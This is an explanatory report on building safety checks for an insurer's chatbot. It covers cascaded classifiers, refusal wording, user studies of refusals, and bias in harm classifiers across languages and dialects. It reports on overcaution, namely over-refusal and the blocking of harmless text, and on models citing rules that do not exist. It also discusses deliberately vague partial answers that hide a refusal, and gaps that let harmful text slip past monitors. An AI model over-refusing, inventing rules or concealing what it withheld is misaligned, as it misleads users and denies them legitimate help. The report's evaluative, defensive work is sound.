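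In a two-stage system, the first stage can raise many false alarms if its flags only send texts to a second check. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (2026) describes such a system, which guards one of Anthropic's models against requests for help with chemical, biological and nuclear weapons. A flag from the first stage sends the text to a stronger classifier instead of triggering a refusal, so the first stage can be a weaker model that uses less compute. This design and other engineering changes cut the compute used by the checks by a factor of 5.4. The first stage accounts for about 77% of the remaining compute because it processes every text.

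A cascade can't catch confident mistakes made by its first stage. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to System 1 Models* (2026) points out that a badly calibrated first stage either passes on too many easy cases, which wastes money, or keeps hard cases it can't handle, and nobody notices the errors. The first stage missed the brisk and warm drafts this way. To find such errors, the insurer could run a random sample of the texts cleared by the first stage through the more expensive model offline.

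In *COGNIT-Guard* (2026), the fast check decides alone when it is at least 70% confident. Its developers chose this handover point using validation data, with an extra penalty for false positives and a limit on waiting time.

### Waiting for the checks

Running the checks in parallel instead of in series cuts the delay they add from the sum of their running times to about the running time of the slowest one. Eight checks that each take 65 milliseconds, the median for Protect's labels, would add 520 milliseconds in series but little more than 65 in parallel.

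Occasional delays matter more when checks run in parallel, because any one slow check holds up the reply. *OpenGuardrails* (Wang and Li, 2025) reports that its guard model answers 95% of requests within 274.6 milliseconds. If eight such checks ran in parallel and their delays were independent, at least one would take longer than that on about a third of replies.

When checks run in series, the software can stop at the first failure and skip the rest. A check that masks personal data can also finish before the next one reads the text. NVIDIA's *Guardrails Configuration* warns that input checks that alter the text can cause errors when run in parallel, because the result may depend on which check finishes first.

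The same documentation describes speculative generation, which reduces the delay from input checks by starting them and the language model at the same time. If the message fails, the software cancels or discards the reply. If 2% of messages are unsafe, the other 98% get their replies sooner, but the deployer pays for some text that is discarded. Output checks still have to wait until the reply is complete.

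### How three frameworks combine checks

NeMo Guardrails runs its checks, called "rails", at five points. Input rails check the user's message, and retrieval rails check any documents the software has looked up. Dialog rails steer the conversation, execution rails control the use of other software, and output rails check the reply. According to NVIDIA's *Guardrails Process*, an input rail can alter a message or reject it, which stops all further processing. NVIDIA's *Guardrail Types* describes output rails that filter, edit or block replies. This is essentially the any-failure rule, with editing as a milder option.

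Dialog rails go further, because they let the deployer decide in advance how a conversation should proceed. *NeMo Guardrails* (Rebedea, Dinu and colleagues, 2023) describes three steps. A language model first summarises the user's message in a short phrase, such as "ask about headline numbers". If the phrase matches a path the deployer has written, the software takes the next step from that path; otherwise, the model chooses it. The model then writes the reply. The insurer could write a path from "express hopelessness" to "ask about suicide and offer a crisis line", so that the assistant would aim for the direct draft from the start. This works only if the model summarises the widow's message correctly. In the 2023 version, the three steps also roughly tripled the time and cost of a reply.

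Rebedea and colleagues also ran an early test of stacked checks, using 100 harmful and 100 helpful prompts. These are the results for text-davinci-003, an OpenAI model of the time. "Blocked" includes refusals by the model itself.

| | Harmful prompts blocked | Helpful prompts blocked |
|---|---|---|
| No checks | 24% | 0% |
| Input check only | 87% | 3% |
| Input and output checks | 97% | 5% |

Adding the output check stopped 10 of the 13 harmful prompts that had got through, but it also blocked 2 more helpful ones. The newer gpt-3.5-turbo refused 93% of the harmful prompts by itself, so the checks had less to add. Both checks together raised this to about 99% and blocked 2% of the helpful prompts. The harmful prompts came from those with the highest harm rating, and the helpful ones were ordinary queries, so the test shows little about borderline messages like the widow's. Both models are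 also long out of date.

OpenGuardrails lets the deployer change the policy with every request. As Wang and Li describe it, a request can include a list of harm categories and a threshold τ. The guard model scores the text much as Shieldstral does and flags it if the score is τ or higher. The insurer could use a low threshold for bereavement claims and a higher one for questions about car insurance, without retraining.

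The setting names are confusing, though. Wang and Li write that high sensitivity means acting on weaker signs of danger, which requires a low threshold, but they also list 0.3 as the "low" value of τ and 0.7 as the "high" one. An administrator who chose "high" for the bereavement line might get the most lenient setting, so entering the number would be safer.

DataRobot, a company that sells software for running AI models, has deployers list their checks in a configuration file. DataRobot's *Moderations guardrails* explains that each check applies to the prompt, the reply or both. A check can have a condition, such as a score above 0.5, and an action, which is to block, report or replace the text. If any check blocks the text, the user gets that check's message. Each condition tests the result of a single check, so deployers can't write a weighted sum of several results directly in the file.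 They could, however, build a model that calculates one and add it as a check.

The software also needs a rule for checks that don't finish in time. By default, DataRobot waits ten seconds for each check and then lets the text through. If the insurer's suicide check stopped working, customers would still get replies, but without that protection. The deployer can choose to block the text instead, but that setting applies to every check in the file, so the insurer would also block replies whenever a minor check, such as one for length, timed out.

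### The trade-offs in "No Free Lunch With Guardrails"

Kumar, Birur and colleagues (2025), in *No Free Lunch With Guardrails*, compared 22 guardrails, including commercial services, guard models and general models with different prompts. They argue that a guardrail can't catch more harm without blocking more harmless text, making replies less useful or slowing the system down. The researchers work for Enkrypt AI, which sells one of the products in the comparison.

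Changing a model's instructions can raise its score on one safety test and lower it on another. With a short prompt, Gemini 2.0 Flash had an F1 of 0.925 on SAGE, a set of harmful requests, and 0.963 on PHTest, a set of harmless prompts that look harmful. When it was instructed to reason step by step, its F1 rose to 0.983 on SAGE but fell to 0.821 on PHTest.

The descriptions of these two sets suggest that all prompts within each set have the same correct label. If so, the share of prompts the model got right is F1/(2 − F1). By that calculation, reasoning cut the miss rate from 14% to 3% but raised the false-positive rate from 7% to 30%. The average time per harmless prompt rose from 0.6 to 1.8 seconds. GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Mistral Large changed in the same directions, but by less.

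A deployer can sometimes reduce both kinds of error by switching to a better but slower check. GPT-4o with a short prompt did better than the service from Guardrails AI on both sets, scoring 0.940 against 0.600 on SAGE and 0.975 against 0.917 on PHTest, but it took about a second, nearly three times as long.

The results also show why a buyer needs both kinds of test. Microsoft's Azure service scored a perfect 1.000 on PHTest but only 0.010 on SAGE, so it flagged almost nothing in either. Amazon's scored 0.922 on SAGE but 0.112 on a public collection of ordinary prompts. By the same conversion, it wrongly flagged about 94% of those prompts, perhaps because many ask the model to play a role, which is also a common trick in attacks. These results are from 2025 and might have been different with other settings.

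### Which products check tone inline?

Most ready-made inline checks deal with harm, privacy or security. Neither Amazon's six content filters nor the example rails on NVIDIA's configuration page include tone, although Rebedea and colleagues say a deployer could control language style with a rail. Splunk's tone classifier is for monitoring, and Future AGI's Protect has no adapter for tone or cultural sensitivity.

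This division is close to the fixed-order rule because harm checks can stop a reply, while tone scores mostly guide later changes to the system. It also fits the evidence on empathy, where LLM judges were much better at ranking whole systems than at grading single replies.

DataRobot is an exception, because its documentation includes two inline examples. In one, an LLM judge applies the guideline "Response must be polite and on-topic" and blocks replies that score 0. However, a note on the same page lists guideline adherence among the metrics that never block anything, whatever action the deployer has chosen. If the note is correct, the software scores replies for politeness but doesn't block impolite ones.

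The other example uses an emotion classifier to block any user message labelled anger, fear, sadness or disgust. If the insurer copied this example, the software would probably block the widow's first message and reply, "Negative emotion detected."

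## What should users see when a check fails?

If the widow sees "Negative emotion detected", she learns how the software has labelled her but nothing about her claim. What she should see instead depends on what went wrong. The deployer should handle a cold but correct letter differently from a dangerous one, and has other options besides sending or blocking a reply.

### Six possible actions

| Action | What the software does | Failure it suits | Example at the insurer |
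|---|---|---|---|
| Block | Sends a prewritten message instead of the reply | Serious harm with no safe version | A request for help forging a death certificate |
| Redact | Masks part of the text and sends the rest | Leaked personal data | Another customer's account number in a letter |
| Rewrite | Rewords the draft but keeps its facts | Wrong tone | The brisk draft about the claim form |
| Regenerate | Discards the draft and asks the model for a new one, with a note on the fault | An omission or a misunderstanding | The warm draft that overlooks the widow's remark |
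| Answer in part | Gives the safe part and states what it leaves out | A request with both innocent and harmful uses | Her question about leftover medicines, answered with how to return them to a pharmacy |
| Hand over | Passes the conversation to a person | Possible danger to someone's life | Her remark that she sees no point in going on |

A reply that fails a tone check should usually be rewritten, because the customer still needs the content. If a brisk draft tells a widow that the policy covers her mortgage, blocking it would keep that news from her. Rewriting doesn't fix a seriously harmful reply, and kinder wording might help it get past a later check that reacts to alarming language.

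Rewriting can also introduce errors. A model told to soften "We pay within ten working days" might drop the deadline or shorten it. The software should therefore run its checks again on the new text and send a prewritten message after one or two failed attempts.

A needless rewrite does much less damage than a needless block, so the insurer can set a low threshold for rewriting cold replies but would need a much higher one for blocking them.

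### A refusal has a tone

The message that replaces a blocked reply also has a tone. If a widow mentions her despair and reads "I can't help with that request", she may feel that she has said something improper.

Models' own refusals have become blunter. Li, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *You Shouldn't Have Asked*, sent 200 harmful prompts to 16 models and had GPT-5.5 label the wording of the 3,200 replies. The models refused 77% of the time. Of these refusals, 70% gave an ethical reason, which faults the request, 6% cited the provider's rules, which makes the company responsible for the refusal, and 23% gave no reason. OpenAI and Anthropic models released in early 2024 apologised in more than 90% of their refusals, but by early 2026 the figure had fallen to between 0 and 4%.

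Refusals about suicide and self-harm were the most sympathetic, yet about 40% of them still described the request as wrong. Li and colleagues point out that clinical guidance recommends a non-judgemental attitude and that people in this state often feel ashamed already. They studied only the wording of refusals, so their results don't show how readers felt. The prompts also asked for harmful content, whereas the widow asked about insurance.

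In another 2% of cases, a safety filter blocked the request and returned only an error code. A deployer that doesn't plan for such codes may show a distressed customer what looks like a technical fault.

### How 480 people rated five kinds of reply

*Let Them Down Easy!* (Zheng, Hu and colleagues, 2025) tested how people react to different refusals. Each of the 480 participants, all in the United States, asked four chatbots two questions each, which gave 3,840 rated replies.

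Before each question, participants read a motive to adopt. With "How do vaccines work?", some were to imagine being a medical student and others were to imagine writing a speech that falsely calls vaccines harmful. GPT-4o had written the replies in advance, in five styles:

- **Direct refusal** declines and gives no reason.
- **Explained refusal** declines and gives a reason.
- **Redirection** declines and offers related information.
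- **Partial compliance** gives general information without the specifics, and doesn't mention that anything is missing.
- **Full compliance** answers the question completely.

Each participant saw four full answers and one reply in each of the other styles, and rated every reply on several 1-to-7 scales. The table gives the averages implied by the published regression.

| Reply | Satisfaction | Transparency | Frustration | Would use again |
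|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full compliance | 5.52 | 5.35 | 2.30 | 5.49 |
| Partial compliance | 4.11 | 4.41 | 3.41 | 4.28 |
| Explained refusal | 2.84 | 4.25 | 4.61 | 3.30 |
| Redirection | 2.78 | 3.58 | 4.57 | 3.24 |
| Direct refusal | 2.07 | 2.72 | 5.15 | 2.51 |

Compared with a full answer, partial compliance lowered satisfaction by 1.41 points and a direct refusal lowered it by 3.45. On each of the other measures in the table, the negative effect of partial compliance was also less than half that of a direct refusal.

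The style of the reply accounted for 22% of the variation in how ethically appropriate people found it, while the motive accounted for only 0.04%. The best predictor of satisfaction was whether the reply matched expectations, but participants gave both ratings at the same time, so the two probably measure much the same thing.

Zheng and colleagues' figures imply that participants who imagined a benign motive reacted more negatively to refusals than those who imagined a malicious one, although the paper concludes the opposite. Adding up all the regression terms for each group gives an average satisfaction with direct refusals of about 1.7 for benign motives and 2.4 for malicious ones. For explained refusals the figures are 2.5 and 3.1, and for partial compliance both are 4.1. The paper based its conclusion only on the interaction terms between reply style and motive. Those terms can't be read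 alone because the regression also includes a term for whether the guardrail acted correctly, and in this experiment style and motive together determine its value. Most of an insurer's customers have innocent purposes, so refusals may annoy them more than the overall averages suggest.

In the same paper, nine models, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, used partial compliance less often than the other kinds of refusal. The GPT-4 models used direct refusal the most, and Claude favoured redirection. The researchers also tested six reward models, which score candidate replies during training and so influence what a language model learns to write. These often ranked partial compliance last, and several ranked direct refusal first when the user's motive was malicious. Zheng and colleagues see this as a gap between training and what users want.

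### Should a deployer copy partial compliance?

The ratings don't show that partial compliance is safe. Participants also liked full answers to malicious requests, rating them about 5.4 for satisfaction and 5.8 for ethical appropriateness, compared with about 4.1 for the appropriateness of a direct refusal. But the questions were mild, on subjects such as classic jokes and the benefits of a balanced diet, and the researchers had screened every reply for harmful content. The high scores therefore don't show that people approve of dangerous help.

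Participants also rated a single prewritten reply. They couldn't ask a follow-up question, and a vague answer had no consequences for them because they had only imagined needing the information. A real customer would probably ask again, notice that the assistant was avoiding the question, and perhaps like it less.

A more serious objection is that this kind of partial compliance is misleading. Zheng and colleagues define it as a reply that "appears cooperative but is deliberately vague, ambiguous, or incomplete", and they told GPT-4o not to say that its replies were limited. Participants still rated these replies slightly higher for transparency than refusals that gave a reason (4.41 against 4.25), so many presumably didn't realise anything was missing.

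Suppose the widow asks whether her own policy pays out whatever the cause of death. The reply "Life policies have terms that vary with the circumstances" is vague in this way, and she might think the insurer can't tell her any more. A more honest partial answer would be "I won't go into that in this chat, but a colleague can go through your policy with you today."

The experiment didn't include a partial answer that stated its limits. The closest was redirection, which openly declined before offering something else, and its average satisfaction was only 2.78. Partial compliance may owe some of its advantage to hiding the refusal. If so, the low rankings that reward models gave it may be justified.

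### What other preference studies add

Earlier research also found that a bare refusal is the worst kind. In *As an AI language model, I cannot*, Wester, Schrills and colleagues (2024) compared four styles of denial in two studies, one about technical limits and one about policy restrictions. Participants found brief denials without a reason more frustrating and less useful, appropriate and relevant. They generally appreciated a diverting style, which steers the user towards something else. In Zheng's experiment, redirection satisfied users no more than an explained refusal did, so the evidence for diverting users is mixed.

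Users don't seem to mind a model stating a concern if it then answers. *LLM Content Moderation and User Satisfaction* (Pasch, 2025) analysed almost 50,000 votes from Chatbot Arena, a website where people compare two models' replies to their own prompt. A classifier sorted the replies by type.

| Type of reply | Won | Lost | Tied |
|---|---|---|---|
| Normal answer | 36% | 33% | 31% |
| Ethical caution, then an answer | 38% | 34% | 28% |
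| Refusal for technical reasons | 16% | 46% | 39% |
| Refusal for ethical reasons | 8% | 51% | 41% |

The voters judged ethical refusals more favorably when the refusals were detailed or the prompt was clearly sensitive. They chose their own prompts, so this evidence is more natural than evidence from role-play. But they often saw a refusal beside another model's full answer, a comparison that an insurer's customer doesn't have.

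In *User preferences for large language model refusals*, Kireyev and Vitorino (2025) used data from the same site, now called LMArena, to estimate how refusals affect which models people choose. They found that proprietary models gave better answers but refused more, which let weaker open models compete for risky prompts. They estimate that making every model follow the same moderation rules could strengthen the proprietary companies' hold on the market. A strict guardrail may therefore send some users to a laxer model instead of stopping them. For example, the widow could ask another chatbot about her husband's medicines, although she couldn't move his policy there.

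User satisfaction is a poor guide to what a system should refuse. In *When AI Says "I Am Unable to Answer"*, Nahar, Lee and colleagues (2026) showed 599 people correct answers, false answers and refusals. They preferred false answers to refusals, even though they rated the false answers less accurate than the correct ones. Giving a reason for a refusal raised satisfaction when refusals were rare but not when they were frequent. These refusals were for lack of knowledge, not for safety, but an insurer faces the same temptation to favor false answers, because customers would probably prefer an invented payment date to "I don't know yet."

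Any reason the assistant gives should also be true. The Oversight Board's *Are LLMs Stifling Political Speech?* reports that models sometimes cited rules that apparently didn't exist. Some said they had a general policy against criticising named leaders, then wrote the same kind of criticism of other leaders. The Board, which reviews Meta's content decisions, wants companies to give users a clear and specific notice when they restrict an answer for legal or policy reasons. An outer layer can do this more reliably than a model, because the software records which check failed. The insurer still has to choose which facts help the reader. "I've hidden an account number that isn't yours" is more useful than "Negative emotion detected", though both are accurate.

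### OpenAI's safe completions

A model can also learn to give the safe part of an answer before any outer check runs. *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions* (Yuan, Sriskandarajah and colleagues, 2025) describes how OpenAI trained GPT-5 to do this. OpenAI's earlier model o3 had learned to judge the request and then either comply or refuse. It gave full details when someone asked in technical language how to ignite a firework compound from a distance, but refused the same information when the wording sounded more suspicious.

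Safe-completion training concentrates on the reply. The model first learns to choose between a direct answer, high-level guidance without operational details, and a polite refusal with alternatives. In a later stage, one reward model scores each reply for safety, s, and another scores it for helpfulness, h. Both scores run from 0 to 1, and the reward is their product:

r = h × s

To use invented scores, full instructions for something dangerous might have h = 1 and s = 0, for a reward of 0. A bare refusal might have h = 0.1 and s = 1, for 0.1, and safe general guidance might have h = 0.6 and s = 1, for 0.6. Helpfulness can't make up for the worst violations here, though it could in a weighted sum. It can still make up for minor ones, since a reply with h = 1 and s = 0.7 gets 0.7, more than the 0.6 for safe guidance.

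OpenAI isolated the effect of the training by building two versions of a smaller model that differed only in that training. On about 9,000 safety-related prompts from ChatGPT users, the safe-completion version was safer when the user's purpose was unclear and about as safe otherwise, except for a small decline on malicious requests about illegal activity. On malicious prompts, its safe replies scored more than a point higher for helpfulness on a scale from 1 to 4. Part of that gain comes from the rubric, which gives a flat refusal a 1.

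Human reviewers then compared the two versions on 2,000 prompts, without seeing OpenAI's policy. They rated 90% of the safe-completion replies safe, compared with 87% for the refusal-trained version. They found the safe-completion reply more helpful in 53% of comparisons and the refusal-trained reply more helpful in 30%.

The mistakes also became less serious. On prompts about biological risks, 14.7% of GPT-5's unsafe replies could have caused moderate or high harm, compared with 42.7% of o3's. GPT-5 differs from o3 in many other ways, so the new training can't account for the whole difference. OpenAI ran these tests itself, and the reviewers judged other people's conversations.

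Safe completions avoid the main fault of the partial compliance that Zheng and colleagues tested. In the published example, GPT-5 openly declines to give detailed instructions for igniting the compound, lists the details it is omitting and suggests where a professional could get them. *ALTSTEER* (2026) similarly aims to steer refusals towards explanations and constructive alternatives while keeping the model's limits in place.

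An insurer that rents its model can't retrain it this way, but it can instruct the model to follow the same pattern when regenerating a reply: "Give the parts that are safe, say what you are leaving out, and tell the customer where to get help with it."

### Do users leave after a refusal?

Ratings and votes don't show what people do next. Kireyev (2026), in *RAW*, studied this using two large collections of real conversations. Language models choose their words partly at random, so the same prompt sometimes gets an answer and sometimes a refusal. Kireyev compared near-identical prompts and checked whether the user sent another message after the model's first reply.

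The logs cover 15 models and gave 13 estimates precise enough to use. In seven, a refusal lowered the share of users who continued, by 3 to 17 percentage points, and the other six showed no clear effect. The largest drop was 17 points, for the original GPT-4 of March 2023. For the January 2024 version, the drop was about 10 points.

Directly comparing refused and answered conversations can greatly exaggerate the effect of refusals on whether users continue, because people who send risky prompts tend to leave early whatever the reply. For one model, Koala, users continued 21 percentage points less often after a refusal, but the difference fell to 3 points once Kireyev adjusted for the prompt.

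Continuing a conversation after a refusal isn't always a good sign. Among GPT-3.5 users who wrote something after a refusal, 78% of the messages repeated or escalated the refused request. A customer may also leave because she has her answer. The study measured only whether a conversation continued, not whether the person ever came back. Its models are old, and many of its users were enthusiasts testing them.

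Kireyev found that short refusals from one version of GPT-4 Turbo lost 16.6 points, while long ones lost 9.6. This fits the ratings studies, but Kireyev didn't set out to separate the effect of refusing from the effect of the wording, and the model may have given short refusals to different kinds of request.

The loss also depends on the users. For GPT-4o it was 7.6 points in general traffic and 2.9 in a sample chosen for risky prompts, so the insurer would need to measure its own. Kireyev's method suits refusals by the model, which vary at random, but works less well for a guard model that always gives the same message the same score. The insurer could instead run an ordinary experiment, sending one reply to half of its blocked customers and a different reply to the other half, and count how many in each group reached a person or completed their claim. Nobody would receive a dangerous answer.

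### Handing over to a person

The goal is for someone to talk to the widow. Recommending outside help is only a start, and the model may stop if she says no. *What do AI chatbots do after users decline therapeutic redirection* (2026) reports a test of 17 chatbots in 2,550 conversations, each opening with a simulated user disclosing suicidal thoughts. The user declined outside help each time the chatbot recommended it, and the researchers counted how many times the chatbot persisted. Flagship models were among both the most and the least persistent. The least persistent group included all four Claude models tested, along with models from DeepSeek, GLM and Kimi.

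More persistence isn't necessarily better, because a customer who has declined three times may close the window. The test counts recommendations, so it can't show which approach helps people, but it does suggest the insurer shouldn't rely on the model alone to keep the offer open. The software could keep a button for requesting a call on the screen for the rest of the conversation, and alert a trained member of staff whether or not the model mentions help again.

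The handover message should say who will call the widow and when. The assistant should still answer her question about the mortgage, so that she doesn't have to choose between help and information. If nobody at the insurer can call at night, the message has to say so and give her the number of a crisis line that is open.

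## Whom do the checks silence, and whom do they leave unprotected?

The insurer's staff call the widow only if a check flags her message. Whether it does may depend on the language or dialect she writes in.

A harm check can fail a group of people by flagging their ordinary speech or by missing abuse aimed at them. Suppose a widower tells the assistant, "My queer family is all I have left." A check that reacts to the word "queer" may block his message. If the assistant replied that men like him should not marry, the same check might pass the reply because it contains no slur.

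*Harm Is Behavioural, Moderation Is Lexical* (Sabadin, Harding and Kingston, 2026) argues that both errors occur because the systems judge a message by its words and surface form instead of by what it does. In the paper's example, "don't tell your mum about our chats" is a step in grooming when an adult stranger sends it to a 13-year-old, but harmless when it comes from an older sibling planning a surprise present.

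If they are right, developers who try to reduce either wrongful flags or missed abuse should measure both. Raising a threshold so that speakers of a dialect are flagged less often also lets through more of the abuse they receive.

### What earlier studies found

Much of the early evidence concerns African American English. Sabadin and colleagues describe a 2019 study by Sap and colleagues, in which models trained on common hate-speech datasets were up to twice as likely to label tweets in this dialect offensive. Part of the bias came from the people who labelled the data. Annotators were less likely to call a tweet offensive when the researchers told them which dialect it was probably in. Also in 2019, Davidson and colleagues found racial bias in classifiers trained on each of five Twitter datasets.

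In a 2022 study, annotators with more racist beliefs were more likely to rate African American English as toxic and less likely to rate anti-Black language as toxic. This is good evidence that both errors can have the same source, though in this study the source was the annotators' beliefs rather than a reliance on vocabulary.

In 2021, Dias Oliva and colleagues ran the tweets of prominent American drag queens through a widely used toxicity-scoring service. Many of the drag queens' accounts scored as more toxic than those of white nationalists. Drag queens often trade mock insults, which help them cope with hostility from outsiders, and the service scored these as real insults.

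HateCheck, which Röttger and colleagues published in 2021, made such errors easier to measure. It has 3,728 short English test cases, grouped by what they test. Some hateful cases share a word with harmless ones, as in "That's only natural for a queer like you" and "We fought hard for queer rights". The researchers tested two trained classifiers and two commercial services. Accuracy on harmless uses of reclaimed slurs ranged from about 18% to 40%. The systems classified harmless swearing almost perfectly, probably because their training data contained plenty of it.

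### Five systems in eleven languages

Sabadin and colleagues used HateCheck and its multilingual successor to test five open systems: a list of offensive words, a toxicity classifier, two sizes of Qwen3Guard, and PolyGuard, a guard model trained for 17 languages. In each language, they compared two kinds of text:

- **Harmless look-alikes**, such as neutral mentions of a group, swearing for emphasis, and replies that quote hate in order to condemn it.
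- **Hate without marked words**, meaning hateful statements that contain no slurs, profanity or explicit insults.

The researchers calculated AUC for the four systems that give scores. The word list only flags or passes a text, so they used balanced accuracy, which is the average of the share of hateful texts flagged and the share of harmless texts passed. They did the same for the native speakers who had labelled the cases when the tests were built. The two measures are equal for yes-or-no decisions, and 0.5 is chance on both. These are the results for five of the eleven languages.

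| Language | Word list | Classifier | Qwen3Guard 0.6B | Qwen3Guard 8B | PolyGuard | Native speakers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| English | 0.43 | 0.52 | 0.73 | 0.84 | 0.87 | 0.99 |
| Spanish | 0.50 | 0.58 | 0.67 | 0.81 | 0.82 | 0.93 |
| French | 0.53 | 0.53 | 0.68 | 0.80 | 0.79 | 0.70 |
| Arabic | 0.48 | 0.56 | 0.55 | 0.59 | 0.59 | 0.86 |
| Romanised Hindi | 0.50 | 0.64 | 0.54 | 0.54 | 0.54 | 0.92 |

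In 51 of the 55 system-language pairings, the system fell reliably short of the native speakers, by 6 to 55 points. Three of the four exceptions are the guard models in French, where the standard was low because the native speakers themselves labelled 55% of the harmless look-alikes hateful. The fourth is PolyGuard in Dutch.

The count of 51 includes all 22 pairings for the word list and the classifier, tools that few deployers would choose today. The count for the three guard models alone is 29 of 33.

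The larger guard models were much better in nine languages, where the average AUC rose from 0.65 for the small Qwen3Guard to 0.81 for both the 8B version and PolyGuard. But they stayed close to chance in Arabic and in Hindi written in Latin letters, as many people type it. The 8B model missed between 9% and 24% of the hate in the nine languages, 63% in Arabic and 77% in romanised Hindi. A buyer who looked only at the average would see a clear improvement and miss that it hardly extended to Arabic or romanised Hindi.

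PolyGuard's training covered both Arabic and Hindi, so a language's presence on a vendor's list is little guarantee of protection. The Latin script may explain the Hindi result, but it can't explain the Arabic one.

A deployer who looked only at false positives would wrongly conclude that the checks treat Hindi fairly. The word list flagged none of the harmless Hindi texts, but it also missed all of the hate, because its Hindi entries are in Devanagari script and matched nothing. The three guard models also flagged fewer harmless texts in Hindi than in any other language, and missed more hate.

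The classifier's typical score for a harmless text was 0.03 in French and 0.83 in Portuguese, so a single threshold of 0.5 passed the typical harmless text in French but flagged it in Portuguese. Setting a separate threshold for each language would even this out, but it can't help much when a system's scores barely separate hate from harmless text.

### Do these results show a single cause?

The systems separate the two kinds of text poorly, but the results don't show why. A guard model that handles Arabic poorly would also score close to chance, whether it classified text by words or by behaviour. Sabadin and colleagues acknowledge that the claim that behaviour is a better target across languages is untested. A proper test would need pairs like the one about keeping chats secret, and they know of no public dataset that has them for grooming, coercion or scams.

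The guard models were also built for a different task, which is to judge requests to a language model under a broad safety policy. This test gave them isolated hateful statements that requested nothing. The cases come from templates, and the harmless texts aren't matched one to one with the hateful ones. Other weaknesses of the test favour the systems. HateCheck has been public for years, so it may be in the systems' training data, and none of the eleven languages is truly short of data.

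All three authors work for or advise Tuteliq, which develops systems for detecting harmful behaviour in conversations. They did not test any of its products and released their code and the results for each case.

General language models do far better on HateCheck as a whole. In *Same Sentence, Different Construct*, Wang and Song (2026) prompted four current models to label every English case, and each had a balanced accuracy above 0.95. The full set includes openly hateful texts, which are easier to label, so the scores aren't directly comparable. Still, they make it hard to argue that current models judge English text mainly by its vocabulary.

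The remaining errors depended partly on which group was targeted. Wang and Song took 325 hateful sentence templates and changed only the group named in them. The model Hy4 Preview missed the hate 8.3 percentage points more often when the sentences named women than when they named six other groups, and DeepSeek Flash missed it 4.4 points more often. The other two models showed little or no gap.

The models' explanations suggest what went wrong. Hy4 tended to treat "I really can't stand women like you" as dislike of one person, but treated the same sentence about trans people as an attack on a group. It made this switch in 22 of 30 templates that it missed for women. Explanations don't always reflect how a model reached its answer. But if these do, Hy4 classified sentences by what they do, as Sabadin and colleagues recommend, and still treated women differently, so a behavioural approach could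 be unfair too.

### A gap that appears by chance

Comparisons between groups contain a statistical trap. Suppose a check has the same true error rate, 10%, in ten languages, and the insurer tests it on 100 messages in each. The measured rates will still differ by luck. The standard deviation of each is

√(0.1 × 0.9 / 100) = 0.03,

or 3 percentage points. The highest of ten such measurements exceeds the lowest by about 3.08 standard deviations on average, so the expected gap is about 9.2 points. One language might show an error rate of 15% and another 6%, though the check treats them identically. With 400 messages per language the expected gap is still 4.6 points, and it grows as the insurer adds languages.

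The usual remedy, a bootstrap interval, doesn't work here. It estimates uncertainty by resampling the data many times, but the gap between the highest and lowest rates can't be negative, so in simulations by Sabadin and colleagues the interval never included a true gap of zero. When the true gap was 10 points, intervals that should have contained it 95% of the time contained it only 64% to 76% of the time.

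They recommend a permutation test instead, in which software shuffles the results among the languages, measures the gap, and repeats this thousands of times. The average gap after shuffling is the gap expected from chance alone. They shuffled whole templates because sentences from the same template tend to succeed or fail together. Here are the gaps in percentage points for three of their systems.

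| System | Error | Measured gap | Gap expected by chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Word list | Harmless text flagged | 52.7 | 8.5 |
| Word list | Hate missed | 45.7 | 19.7 |
| Qwen3Guard 8B | Harmless text flagged | 11.2 | 11.6 |
| Qwen3Guard 8B | Hate missed | 68.6 | 23.5 |
| PolyGuard | Harmless text flagged | 12.3 | 12.6 |
| PolyGuard | Hate missed | 39.3 | 12.7 |

For the two larger guard models, the differences between languages in missed hate are real, but the differences in flagging harmless texts are no larger than chance would produce. This weakens one of the paper's main findings, that Arabic suffers both errors. PolyGuard flagged 69.0% of harmless Arabic texts, more than in any other language, and missed 15.9% of Arabic hate, more than in any language except Hindi. By the paper's own test, Arabic's highest rate of flagging could easily be due to chance.

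For each kind of error, Sabadin and colleagues recommend that an evaluation report:

- the error rate for every language or dialect, with the number of cases and a 95% interval;
- the gap between the best- and worst-served groups, at a stated threshold;
- the gap that chance would produce, and the result of the permutation test;
- the error rate of the worst-served group, with its interval.

They also want a measure like AUC for each language, compared with native speakers' scores on the same cases. To detect that one language's error rate is 10 percentage points above a baseline of 10%, an evaluator needs about 200 cases per language. Detecting a 5-point difference takes about 800. The evaluator needs that many harmless cases and that many harmful ones, and these numbers assume that the cases are independent.

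Real audits often have far fewer examples per group. Subasi and Chudziak (2026), in *Where Does the Asymmetry Enter?*, rebuilt a published classifier for TikTok videos and tested it on 790 clips. The classifier wrongly flagged 16.7% of safe clips whose language the software couldn't identify, and 8.7% of safe English clips. But the higher figure is only 2 clips out of 12. If one of those two had passed, the gap would have disappeared.

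A reliable difference did appear earlier in the system. The classifier reads only the first 64 word pieces of each clip's text. The software splits Vietnamese into more pieces than English, so the limit cuts off more of a Vietnamese clip's text. An insurer that limits message length to save money could create a similar disadvantage even if every check worked correctly.

### Recent audits by dialect and identity

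Kim, Choi and Kim (2026), in *Not Safe for All*, used GPT-5.4 to rewrite image requests in five English dialects and ran them through safety filters. One open filter wrongly flagged 15.6% of harmless requests in standard American English, 32.4% in African American English and 43.8% in Chicano English, but only 8.0% in Jamaican English. Random typos that changed the text about as much, by the researchers' measure, barely affected these rates, so the filter was reacting to something in the dialects themselves.

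OpenAI's moderation service erred in the other direction, catching 30.0% of harmful requests in standard English but 25.4% in Jamaican English. Typos explain more than half of this drop. No native speakers wrote or checked the requests, and a language model's version of a dialect may be closer to caricature than to ordinary speech.

*Epistemic Injustice in Language Models* (Stranisci, Pranav and colleagues, 2026) tested three guard models on sentences from the web. Llama Guard 3 flagged 38.1% of sentences mentioning transgender people and 21.5% of those mentioning cisgender people. It flagged 30.1% of sentences mentioning women and 19.4% of those mentioning men. The other two models showed the same pattern.

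Unlike Wang and Song, Stranisci and colleagues didn't hold the rest of the sentence constant, so these gaps mix bias with differences in content. For example, Llama Guard flagged 95.9% of sentences that mention Central Americans, but 99.3% of them also contained a term from a list of sexual vocabulary, and many may have been pornographic advertisements. All the sentences in this comparison had already set off at least one filter used to clean training data.

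In a sample of 500 sentences, two annotators would have kept 91.3% of the text that the guard models flagged. However, the researchers had chosen the sample to include many disputed cases, and the annotators were deciding whether to keep text for training a model. One sentence they wanted to keep advertises call girls, and an insurer would be unlikely to want its assistant to repeat it.

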